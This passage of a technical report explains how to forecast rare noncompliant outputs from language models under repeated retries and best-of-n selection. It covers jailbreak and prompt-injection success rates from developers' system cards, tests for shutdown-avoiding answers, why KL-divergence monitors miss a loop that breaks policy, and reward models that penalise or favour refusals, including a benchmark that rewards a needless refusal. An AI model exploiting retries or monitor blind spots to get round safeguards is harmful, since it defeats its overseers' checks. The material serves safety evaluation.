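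Fewer draws per request are often enough. One SABER forecast for 50 attempts, made from only ten draws per request, was within 0.25 points of the true rate, while the simple forecast was off by 22.7 points. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised SABER's average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. In a simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 draws, the best estimate of α came from about ten draws on each of 1,000 requests. An evaluator who has to choose should therefore add requests before adding draws per request.

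The method can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a chosen average success rate. From 200 draws per request, SABER predicted that a 95% rate would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, so none of these forecasts extended far beyond the 200 draws.

### Rankings can reverse

Feng and colleagues also found that an attack that succeeds more often on one attempt can succeed less often over many. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. The fitted distributions explain this. The attack that started ahead had a higher average p (about 27%, compared with about 15%) but a lower α (0.16, compared with 0.37). By 1,000 attempts, its measured success rate was 75%, and the other attack's was 93%.

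An average p of 27% with a small α means the attack works often on some requests and almost never on many others, so extra attempts add little. Under the paper's formula, the failure rate falls as n^(−α), so a small α makes risk grow slowly, although the paper states at one point that it makes risk grow fast.

The same reversal could mislead someone choosing a model for the database pipeline. Suppose model A has a p of 2% on half of the deletion prompts and zero on the rest, while model B has a p of 0.5% on all of them. B looks twice as safe on single outputs, because its average p is 0.5% compared with 1% for A. But after 1,000 attempts at each prompt, A has issued the command for half of the prompts and B for more than 99%.

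### Other ways to fit the same curve

Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed forecasting from the distribution of p, because they had proved that its shape near zero sets the exponent. Their estimator sorts prompts into bins by measured success rate, with a separate bin for those that never succeeded, and chooses the distribution that best reproduces the number of prompts in each bin. They compared it with the usual method, which fits a straight line to the average curve on logarithmic axes. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the new estimator's relative error was about ten times smaller, which they described as equivalent to needing 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples. The comparison tested only estimates of the exponent, and only on data built to follow a power law.

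Kazdan and colleagues found a bias in that estimator. When they simulated 10,000 problems with p spread evenly between 0 and 1 and took 100 draws from each, its fit put too much weight on very small values of p. They replaced the bins with the same beta-binomial fit that SABER uses. They tested this method with a budget of 10,000 samples spread over a whole dataset, and used 10,000 further samples per problem to measure the true curve. They report that it did as well as or better than the older methods for every model and budget they tried.

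They also explain why a straight line through the average curve goes wrong. The points on the line all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. A small test may also use too few attempts to reach the range where the curve follows its power law. Suppose the average failure rate after n attempts is 0.9/n + 0.1/n^0.1. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten, because most of the prompts succeed quickly. A line through those two points on log-log axes predicts a failure rate of about 0.08% at 10,000 attempts. The true rate is about 4%, because the slowly falling second term dominates by then.

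Kazdan and colleagues advise using the draws on the hardest prompts. If an evaluator knew every p, the paper's formula would put the most draws on prompts with a p near 1/(2n), which is 0.05% for a forecast at n = 1,000 attempts. On real data, they found it hard to separate how much this rule helped from how much the better fit helped. They also warn that the method, like the retry formula, assumes fresh draws with a fixed p.

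### The riskiest prompt in a large deployment

A retry loop sends one prompt many times, whereas a model's developer faces many different prompts, most sent once, and wants to know whether any will produce a noncompliant output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the "elicitation probability", the chance that one output sampled for a given query shows a particular behavior. When that behavior is noncompliance, the elicitation probability is the per-sample rate p.

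Their forecasts concern the largest values of p among the queries, whereas the power law depends on the smallest. If a deployment receives 100,000 queries, its riskiest query should have a p near the level that only one query in 100,000 exceeds. An evaluator with 1,000 test queries has never seen that level and has to extrapolate to it:

1. Measure p for each of the test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
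3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment, and convert the score back into a p.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three kinds of distribution. If it is the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a score falls in a straight line at the high end. This means that −ln p for the riskiest of n queries shrinks as a power of n.

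In an invented example with two points instead of ten, one test query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 100,000. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 multiplies −ln p by 0.833, and the forecast applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase.

| Riskiest query out of | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
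| 10,000 (forecast) | 9.6 | 0.007% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 8.0 | 0.03% |

The same forecasts also give an estimate of the total risk, which is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each once. It is one minus the product of the refusal probabilities, as in the retry formula, except that each query has its own p. Many queries with a small p can together make the total risk high.

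### How often the tail forecasts are right

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of harmful information. They measured p on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models (the versions before safety training). Estimating a tiny p by sampling would have taken too many samples, so they mostly used the probability of one harmful sentence, which they could compute directly from the model's token probabilities. This measure excludes every other wording of the same content.

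When the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000 was forecast from 900 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Each set of 100,000 queries allowed only one such split, so the 86% probably comes from no more than 76 forecasts. Across all the sizes tested, from 100 to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployed ones, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

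The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude across all sizes, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by one order of magnitude or less, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the true probabilities were tiny, so the errors are small in absolute terms, but they would add up over a deployment of a billion queries.

Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not only the highest. They call the baseline log-normal because it makes −ln p log-normal. Biroli's law makes p itself log-normal and concerns the low end of the distribution, so the comparison doesn't test it. The baseline's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the riskiest query's p in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. An unbiased method would underestimate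 half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate the risk, the opposite of SABER's bias. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer an overestimate.

In a smaller test that came closer to counting actual refusals, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the harmful information. Their forecasts of the riskiest query's p were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of them were right about whether that p would exceed 0.5.

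They also tested the method on behavior that no attacker was trying to elicit. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that avoids being shut down. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18, on questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability of a misaligned answer above 0.5, which are the cases that need a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does with a real database.

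### The part of the curve with no data

Each method assumes a shape for the part of the distribution that the test didn't reach. SABER and the estimators of Schaeffer and Kazdan assume that the prompts with the smallest p follow the curve fitted to the others. Jones and colleagues assume that the riskiest queries continue the line through the ten riskiest in the test. They chose the Gumbel form over the other two partly by analogy with how models improve with more training.

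A test with few draws per request can miss differences that matter over many attempts. Suppose that 100 of the 500 requests in a set have a p of 0.001%, and that a second set is identical except that these 100 have a p of exactly zero. With 100 draws per request, a test makes 10,000 draws on the 100 requests in the first set and gets no noncompliant output about 90% of the time. When that happens, the test can't distinguish the two sets. After 100,000 attempts per request, about 63 of the 100 requests have succeeded in the first set and none in the second.

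The dispute over the exponent in the previous section is about attempt counts beyond the data. Goodness-of-fit checks don't settle it, because they test the fit only where there are data. A more useful check is to hide part of the data, as Feng and colleagues did, and forecast it from the rest. A developer with 1,000 draws per prompt can forecast the result at 1,000 from the first 100 and compare that forecast with the actual result. The developer can then treat a forecast for 10,000 as no more accurate than the first.

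At the high end, the equivalent danger is a kind of query missing from the test set. If one query in 50,000 uses a wording that the model nearly always accepts, a test of 1,000 queries will probably include none, and the line through the other queries won't account for it. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that users may change what they ask, and that their largest forecasts went only three orders of magnitude beyond the test.

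Angell and colleagues make the rare outputs common, so they don't have to assume a shape. Their method, importance sampling, draws from a substitute model that produces harmful outputs often, then corrects for the difference. If the substitute writes a particular deletion command half the time, and the original model would write it once in 10,000 draws, each occurrence counts as 0.0002 instead of 1. Half of the draws count as 0.0002 and the rest as 0, so the average is 0.0001, the original model's p. The estimate is right on average for any substitute that can produce every output the original can.

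Choosing a good substitute is difficult. If it hardly ever produces some form of noncompliance that the original model produces, a limited sample will probably miss that form, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error. The method also needs the original model's probability for each output. The company in the database example could get this from an open model, but often not through a commercial interface. And because the method works on one prompt's p at a time, it gives no estimate for prompts that nobody has thought to test.

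### Which developers report several attempt counts

An outsider can apply these methods only to published figures, and a single success rate isn't enough. Most of the available figures concern prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. An attempt succeeds if the agent follows the planted instructions.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that only Anthropic reported results at several numbers of attempts. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and neither Google's documents for Gemini 3 nor Meta's for Llama showed how success grew with attempts.

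In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, attack success rates varied widely by setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the model in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. With the safeguards on, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%.

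The table compares some reported rates with the rates the retry formula gives if every scenario has the same p. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Reported | Same p everywhere |
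|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.999% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The reported rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts in every row. This is expected if some scenarios are much harder than others, but dependence between attempts could have the same effect. For Opus 4.5, the failure rate fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37% at 100, an exponent of about 0.25. If the exponent stayed at 0.25, the success rate at 1,000 attempts would be about 79%. But the exponent had risen from about 0.16 between one and ten attempts, so 79% is more likely to be too low than too high.

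The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reported a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts against the model, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to Schneier on Security, the most robust model from another developer was Muse Spark at 16.5%, and the three GPT-5.6 models ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published these figures for OpenAI's models.

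A program that retries automatically can easily make more than 15 attempts, and a 2.0% success rate at 15 is compatible with very different rates at 1,000. If every scenario had the same chance p of success per attempt, p would be about 0.13%, and at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed 74% of the time. If 2% of the scenarios succeed on the first attempt and the rest never do, the rate at 1,000 attempts would still be 2%. Counting the successes in each scenario would distinguish these cases.

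## How far does picking the best of n samples shift a model's outputs?

With ten attempts, the retry loop in the database example returns the deletion command 9.56% of the time, compared with 1% for a single draw. The loop makes the command 9.56 times as likely and a deferral 0.914 times as likely. These factors are likelihood ratios, the probability of an output after selection divided by its probability under the base distribution.

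The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses all the ratios into one number. It is the average of their natural logarithms, weighted by how often the program returns each output:

KL divergence = sum over outputs of (probability after selection) × ln(likelihood ratio)

For the ten-attempt loop, the divergence is 0.0956 × ln(9.56) + 0.9044 × ln(0.914) = 0.216 − 0.082 = 0.134 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if selection changes nothing.

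This calculation treats all deletion commands as one output and all deferrals as another. The grouping doesn't affect the result, because the loop checks only whether an output is a refusal and so multiplies the probability of every wording of the command by the same factor. That factor is (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p, which is also the average number of draws the loop makes.

### The distribution after selection

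A selector such as a reward model gives finer scores than a refusal check. If it never gives two draws the same score, each output has a rank u, the share of the base distribution that scores lower. An output with a rank of 0.9 scores higher than 90% of single draws.

The rank of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since 10% of draws land in the top 10% by definition, 1% in the top 1%, and so on. Best-of-n selection returns the highest of n such ranks. That highest rank is at most t only if all n ranks are, which happens with probability t^n. The rate at which this probability grows with t is n × t^(n−1), and that is the density of the returned output's rank. A single draw has a density of 1 everywhere, so for an output of rank u:

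likelihood ratio = n × u^(n−1)

With n = 4, the median output (u = 0.5) becomes half as likely, and an output at the very top becomes four times as likely. Selection makes the top 37% of outputs (u > 0.63) more likely and the rest less likely. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same ratio in a more general setting.

Since u can't exceed 1, no output becomes more than n times as probable. The same cap holds for any selector, whether or not it uses ranks or allows ties, because a program can only return an output that it has drawn, and the chance that a particular output appears somewhere in n draws is at most n times its chance of appearing in one. The cap also applies to the total probability of any group of outputs. The draws don't need to be independent, as long as each one, taken alone, follows the base distribution.

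In the database example, a program that keeps the best of four outputs therefore issues the deletion command at most 4% of the time, however it scores them. If the draws are independent, the exact limit is 3.94%, the success rate at four attempts, and a program that scores outputs by checking for refusals reaches it. The cap of np is no longer useful once n reaches 1/p, which is 100 attempts here, because it is then 100%.

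When selection happens in layers, the sample counts multiply. If a framework returns the best of four draws, and the developer's own program keeps the best of 25 such results by the same score, the final rank is at most t with probability (t^4)^25, or t^100. This is best-of-100 selection, even though the number 100 appears in neither piece of code.

### Deriving the divergence

With no ties, the average of the log-ratio over the returned outputs is an integral over the rank:

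KL = ∫ n u^(n−1) × ln(n u^(n−1)) du, for u from 0 to 1

1. Split the logarithm into ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The integral becomes ln n × ∫ n u^(n−1) du + (n − 1) × ∫ n u^(n−1) ln u du.
2. The first of these integrals is 1, because it adds up the whole density. That leaves ln n.
3. For the other, integrate by parts, using the fact that n u^(n−1) is the derivative of u^n. This gives [u^n ln u] − ∫ u^n × (1/u) du.
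4. The bracket is zero at both ends, since ln 1 = 0 and u^n ln u shrinks to zero as u does. The remaining integral of u^(n−1) is 1/n, so the whole expression is −1/n.
5. Multiply by n − 1 and add ln n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Outputs drawn n | Largest likelihood ratio | Share of outputs that become more likely | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 16 | 17% | 1.84 |
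| 100 | 100 | 4.5% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 5.91 |

Best-of-n selection can multiply an output's probability by at most n, and the average log-ratio is less than one nat below ln n. Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds about 2.3 nats once n is large. A shift of a few nats can almost completely change what the program returns. At n = 100, for example, 99% of what best-of-n selection returns comes from the top 4.5% of outputs.

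### Why the formula is only an upper limit

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the divergence of best-of-n selection is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers had long used as the exact value. Their counterexample to the exact formula is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. For any n, selection can raise the better output's probability from 50% to at most 100%, so its likelihood ratio never exceeds 2 and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula exceeds that value at n = 5 and keeps growing.

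The error comes from treating every draw as having its own rank. An output with a base probability of 1% covers an interval of ranks 0.01 wide. The derivation above lets the likelihood ratio rise across that interval, but the program returns the same output wherever in the interval the draw falls, so the output has only one ratio, the average. Replacing a varying ratio with its average can only lower the divergence or leave it unchanged.

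In the retry loop with p = 1%, deferrals occupy the ranks from 0 to 0.99 and commands the ranks from 0.99 to 1. With 100 attempts, the formula gives a ratio that rises from 0 to 37 across the deferrals and from 37 to 100 across the commands. The actual ratio is 0.37 for every deferral and 63.4 for every command, so the true divergence is 0.634 × ln(63.4) + 0.366 × ln(0.37) = 2.27 nats, compared with the formula's 3.62.

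| Attempts n | Likelihood ratio of the command | True divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.13 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 2.27 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 4.60 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 4.61 | 8.21 |

Beirami and colleagues assume that different outputs always have different scores. That assumption fails for a retry loop, which gives thousands of differently worded deferrals the same score of 0. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the upper limit without it. The proof requires only that selection among outputs with equal scores does not change their relative odds, which holds if the program keeps the earliest of the tied outputs or picks one at random. Mroueh also showed that the formula is exact when the scores vary continuously and each output has its own score.

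The size of the correction depends on the prompt and the selector. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, and scores never tie, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For an essay prompt on which no text has more than a one-in-a-million chance, the error is at most 0.02 nats at n = 100, so the formula is close. It is less accurate when the model has few likely answers. For a set of equally likely outputs, the true divergence levels off once n is about as large as the set. With Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, the formula was already far off at about 20 draws on prompts such as a question about the capital of France.

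Coarse scores also limit the shift, even if the model never repeats itself. Suppose a program selects code by whether it passes a test suite, and 30% of single draws pass. Selection can multiply a passing output's probability by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so the divergence can't exceed about 1.2 nats at any n. In general, selection can't multiply an output's probability by more than n, or by more than 1 divided by the total base probability of all outputs with the same score.

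Beirami and colleagues also propose estimating the true divergence using the base model's probability of the output the program returned. If we treat the retry loop with 100 attempts as a model with two outputs, the estimate is 3.59 nats when the loop returns the command and 0.01 when it returns a deferral. Neither is close to the true divergence, but the average over many runs is 2.28, which is almost exactly right. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the average estimate is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this.

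### Retrying without a cap

If the loop has no attempt budget, it returns a particular deletion command in one of many ways: on the first draw, or on the second after one refusal, or on the third after two. If the model writes that command with probability P, these chances add up to

P + (1 − p)P + (1 − p)²P + ... = P/p

Every refusal ends up with a probability of zero, and every non-refusal becomes 1/p times as likely, where p is the base model's probability of not refusing. The result is the base distribution conditioned on non-refusal. The relative frequencies of the non-refusals stay the same, so if the model wrote one form of the command twice as often as another before, it still does.

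Every returned output has the same ratio, so the divergence is ln(1/p), or 4.61 nats in the database example. Beirami and colleagues derive this for any program that keeps sampling until a score reaches a threshold. In the table above, the capped loop approaches the same value.

The n-fold cap doesn't apply to a loop that resamples until it gets a command, because the loop has no fixed n. The size of the shift depends only on p, the probability that a single sample is a command. If further training cut p from 1% to 0.01%, the likelihood ratio would go from 100 to 10,000 and the divergence from 4.6 to 9.2 nats. The loop would take longer and its outputs would be further from the model's normal behavior, but it would still return a command every time.

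The developer can estimate this divergence from a log of attempt counts, without knowing p, provided that p stays the same from draw to draw. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the loop succeeds on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M − 1) equals ln(1/p) on average. The sum is 0 for a run that succeeds on the first draw and about 4.8 for one that succeeds on the 69th.

### The best win rate for a given divergence

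Researchers track the divergence because they use best-of-n selection to improve models and want everything else about the models to stay the same. A common measure of improvement is the win rate, the probability that the selected output scores higher than a fresh single draw. Without ties, the win rate is n/(n + 1), because the n samples and the fresh draw are independent and each is equally likely to score highest. That is 80% for n = 4 and about 99% for n = 100.

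Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked whether any other method could get a higher win rate than best-of-n at the same divergence. The best possible method does, but only slightly. It multiplies each output's probability by e^(cu), where u is the output's rank on a scale from 0 to 1 and c sets how strongly the method favors high ranks, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Best-of-n multiplies by n × u^(n−1) instead. The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where the optimal method gets about 67.6% and best-of-n gets 66.7%, and it falls to about 0.4 points at n = 4. Gui and colleagues are therefore right to call best-of-n "essentially optimal".

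Resampling until a score passes a threshold gives a slightly lower win rate than best-of-n at the same divergence. At 0.64 nats, the win rate is about 74%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. This is because thresholding raises the probability of every passing output by the same factor, including those that barely pass.

With a 0-or-1 score, there is no such difference, and the retry loop is exactly optimal. Any program that returns the deletion command 63.4% of the time must have a divergence of at least 2.27 nats from the base distribution. The loop with 100 attempts has exactly that divergence, because it changes the balance between commands and deferrals but not the odds within each group. So a monitor that looked for general changes in style or ability among the returned commands would find none, even though the loop breaks the policy.

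This makes a small divergence weak evidence that refusals have survived. Beirami and colleagues suggest that their limit could help risk teams keep a deployed system close to a safe base model. It can, but the guarantee is loose for rare outputs. If all that a risk team knows is that the divergence is at most 0.64 nats, the deletion command could still have gone from 1% to about 26%. Knowing that the program drew only four outputs puts the limit at 3.9%. The divergence is an average, and an average can stay low while one rare output becomes many times likelier, whereas the cap applies to every output separately. (The safety guarantee for quantilizers, which a later section covers, rests on a cap of the same kind.)

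Gui and colleagues themselves question the measure because policies with the same divergence can behave very differently. In their experiments, answer length varied a great deal without a matching change in the estimated divergence. They also note that the divergence is hard to estimate accurately, because the estimate has to be made from a limited sample of very long texts.

To save computation, a model can be trained to imitate best-of-n selection, so that a single draw gives roughly what the best of eight would have given. If the imitation were exact, the trained model's per-sample rate of non-refusal on a given prompt could be up to eight times the original's. A retry loop with 100 attempts would then be equivalent to up to 800 draws from the original model. Whether the rate rises at all depends on the score used in training, and a score that rewards refusals would lower it.

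### Softening the choice

A smoothed version of best-of-n selection draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/λ), so the top scorer is the most likely pick but not a certain one. The constant λ works like a sampling temperature. When λ is near 0, the method is nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n selection, which always returns the top scorer. When λ is very large, the choice is almost uniform, which is nearly the same as drawing one output from the base distribution.

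*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the method under that name and gave an example where plain best-of-n is far from optimal. A model has three outputs with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. With n = 4, plain best-of-n raises the middle output from 20% to 50%, although it scores only slightly better than the most common one. The average score stays below the best possible for the same divergence from the original model until n reaches about 50. This is consistent with Gui and colleagues' result, because the win rate depends only on the order of the scores, which is all that best-of-n uses, while the average score also depends on their sizes.

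Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, add a limit on how far the smoothed version can move a model. If scores run from 0 to R, then, in the notation used here and as their 2025 workshop version derives it:

KL ≤ ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−R/λ)) )

As λ grows, the right-hand side approaches ln 1 = 0, as it should, because selection then has no effect. As λ shrinks to 0, it rises to ln n, which is up to one nat looser than the bound that Beirami and colleagues proved for plain selection. The proof also establishes the stronger result that no output's likelihood ratio exceeds the expression inside the logarithm. As n grows, that expression approaches e^(R/λ), which doesn't depend on n.

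Smoothed selection could make a rare non-refusal much less likely to be returned than plain selection does. Suppose the database pipeline drew 100 outputs, scored commands 1 and deferrals 0, and chose among them with λ = 0.5. The limit on the ratio is 6.9, and the exact probability of returning the command is 6.6%, compared with 63.4% under plain selection. Raising n to a million would increase that 6.6% only to about 6.9%. The same setting would still filter out most malformed outputs, which is the purpose of retries. If 10% of a model's outputs were malformed, smoothed selection over many draws would return a malformed one about 1.5% of the time. However, the program has to draw all n outputs before choosing, and it sometimes throws away a good one.

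Aminian and colleagues instead aimed to handle selectors whose scores are only a rough guide to quality. They used OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to answer prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, and selected among the answers with either a strong or a weak reward model. Another language model judged the true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell when n became large, and smoothing reduced this drop. Their analysis favors plain best-of-n when the scores have no errors.

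The theory behind the smoothing result is less firm than the experiment. Aminian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their upper limit on the shortfall from the best possible policy is lower for the smoothed method than for plain best-of-n. This comparison doesn't establish which method actually has the smaller shortfall. The experiment covers one small generator and two reward models.

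## Does picking the best-scoring sample favor noncompliant ones?

Best-of-n selection can make a noncompliant output up to n times as likely, or it can make one less likely, depending on how high the selector ranks noncompliant outputs. Suppose the database pipeline no longer looks for a command, but instead draws 16 outputs and keeps the one that scores highest for usefulness. Nobody involved wants the model to break the policy.

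Let s(u) be the noncompliant share of the outputs at rank u. The selected output's rank has the density n × u^(n−1), as before, so:

noncompliant share after selection = ∫ n u^(n−1) × s(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same integral to calculate the average true quality of a selected output. The version here replaces true quality with 1 for a noncompliant output and 0 for any other.

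The average of s(u) over all ranks is p, so the integral also equals p times the average of n × u^(n−1) over the noncompliant outputs. With 16 draws, n × u^(n−1) is only about 0.0005 for a noncompliant output of median rank (u = 0.5).

### Three selectors, and some in between

With p = 1% and n = 16, three simple selectors give very different results.

- A selector that always ranks noncompliant outputs highest returns one whenever the 16 draws include one, which happens 1 − 0.99^16 = 14.9% of the time. This is the retry loop again.
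- A selector that is indifferent to compliance has s(u) = 1% at every rank, so the share stays at 1%.
- A selector that always ranks noncompliant outputs lowest returns one only if all 16 draws are noncompliant. The chance is 0.01^16, or 10^(−32).

Developers rely on the third case when they use best-of-n to make a model safer. Even if the model broke the policy in half its samples, such a selector would return a noncompliant output only about once in 65,000 requests.

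Real selectors are inconsistent, and the table adds two that are. It also shows what happens with more or fewer draws.

| Where noncompliant outputs rank (p = 1%) | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the top | 3.9% | 14.9% | 63.4% |
| Half at the top, half at the bottom | 2.0% | 7.7% | 39.4% |
| One in ten at the top, the rest at the bottom | 0.4% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| Spread evenly | 1% | 1% | 1% |
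| All at the bottom | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The selector in the third row scores the deferral higher in 90% of comparisons between a deferral and a command. With two draws, it cuts the noncompliant share from 1% to 0.2%. But from 11 draws on, the share is higher than it would be without selection, because the one command in ten that the selector misranks scores above every deferral.

A pairwise preference rate therefore isn't enough to predict the result of best-of-n selection. The selectors in the second and fourth rows both prefer the deferral half the time, but at n = 16 one returns the command almost eight times as often as the other. This limits most of the evidence on real reward models, which consists of pairwise comparisons or average scores.

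### How reward models score refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Let Them Down Easy!* They tested five reward models then near the top of a public leaderboard, and also used GPT-4o as a judge. They used 45 harmless-looking queries of their own and 440 from CASE-Bench, a set of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in context. Each query came with a benign motive, a malicious motive or none. The models scored five kinds of response: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a vague partial answer and a full answer.

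When a harmless-looking query came with a malicious motive, most of the reward models switched from favoring full and partial answers to favoring refusals, whether or not the refusals gave reasons. On the CASE-Bench queries, QRM-Gemma and a Tulu model ranked the full answer highest whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower.

If that ordering held for every draw, the first two would behave like the top row of the table on those requests. The experiment doesn't show that it does, because it ranks kinds of response that GPT-4o was asked to write, rather than repeated draws from one model. Some of the full answers also wouldn't break any policy, since the requests can be harmless.

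Zheng and colleagues also asked 480 people to rate responses to 20 of their own queries. The participants preferred full answers to every kind of refusal, even when playing someone with a malicious motive. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, found a similar pattern in nearly 50,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' responses. Refusals on ethical grounds won significantly less often than ordinary answers.

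A reward model trained on such votes would probably learn to give refusals lower scores. *WildReward* (2026) builds a reward model from users' reactions in ordinary conversations and includes a separate step to identify justified refusals. In that step, a language model checks whether the response was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful.

Selectors that use a language model as the judge may instead favor refusals. Pasch's *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025) reports that such judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users do, but finds no such difference for technical refusals, such as a model's statement that it lacks current data. Replacing a reward model trained on votes with a language-model judge could therefore change whether selection raises or lowers the refusal rate, even if n and the underlying model stay the same.

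The judge's instructions matter too. The rating guidance in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) gives a refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a useful next step or tries to reduce the harm. The rubric in *RM-OPD* (2026) allows a limited but helpful answer to beat a bare refusal, though it includes a warning that specific detail can itself be the harm. The deferral in the database example would probably score well under either, because it explains the problem and suggests asking someone, but a one-line "I can't do that" might lose to a reckless answer.

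Some scores penalize refusals deliberately, because developers also want to stop models from refusing harmless requests. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward for harmless prompts is the average of a helpfulness model's score and a score from GPT-5-mini that discourages refusals. That is sensible for prompts known to be harmless, but a best-of-n pipeline that used the same score on every prompt would favor noncompliant outputs on the requests that the policy says to refuse.

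### What the benchmarks measure

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. *RewardBench* (2024) contains 100 dangerous and 100 offensive prompts for which the reward model should prefer a refusal to an answer. It also includes prompts that sound unsafe but aren't, for which it should prefer the answer, so a reward model that always prefers refusals can't do well on both. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), makes the reward model pick one correct response out of four.

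That format is closer to best-of-4 selection, but one response in four is correct by design, while 99 in 100 are correct in the database example. A benchmark with ready-made responses also can't measure how a reward model ranks the rare noncompliant outputs that a particular model writes.

*RewardBench 2* also has labeling errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six items in the benchmark's safety subset. One asks for a *Game of Thrones* episode script. The benchmark marks a refusal on copyright grounds as correct and a fan-fiction outline as wrong, so it rewards a needless refusal.

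*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested how well reward models cope with realistic disturbances and found nearly all of them at high risk on safety items. The problem was much more visible on *RewardBench 2* than on another benchmark, RM-Bench, with some models' total risk several times higher. A good score on one safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a selector resembles the bottom row of the table.

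*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a scorer used in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its outputs), not for best-of-n selection. Each response gets one score for safety and one for helpfulness, and a definite violation gets zero reward however helpful it is. A well-reasoned refusal or a safe alternative can count as helpful.

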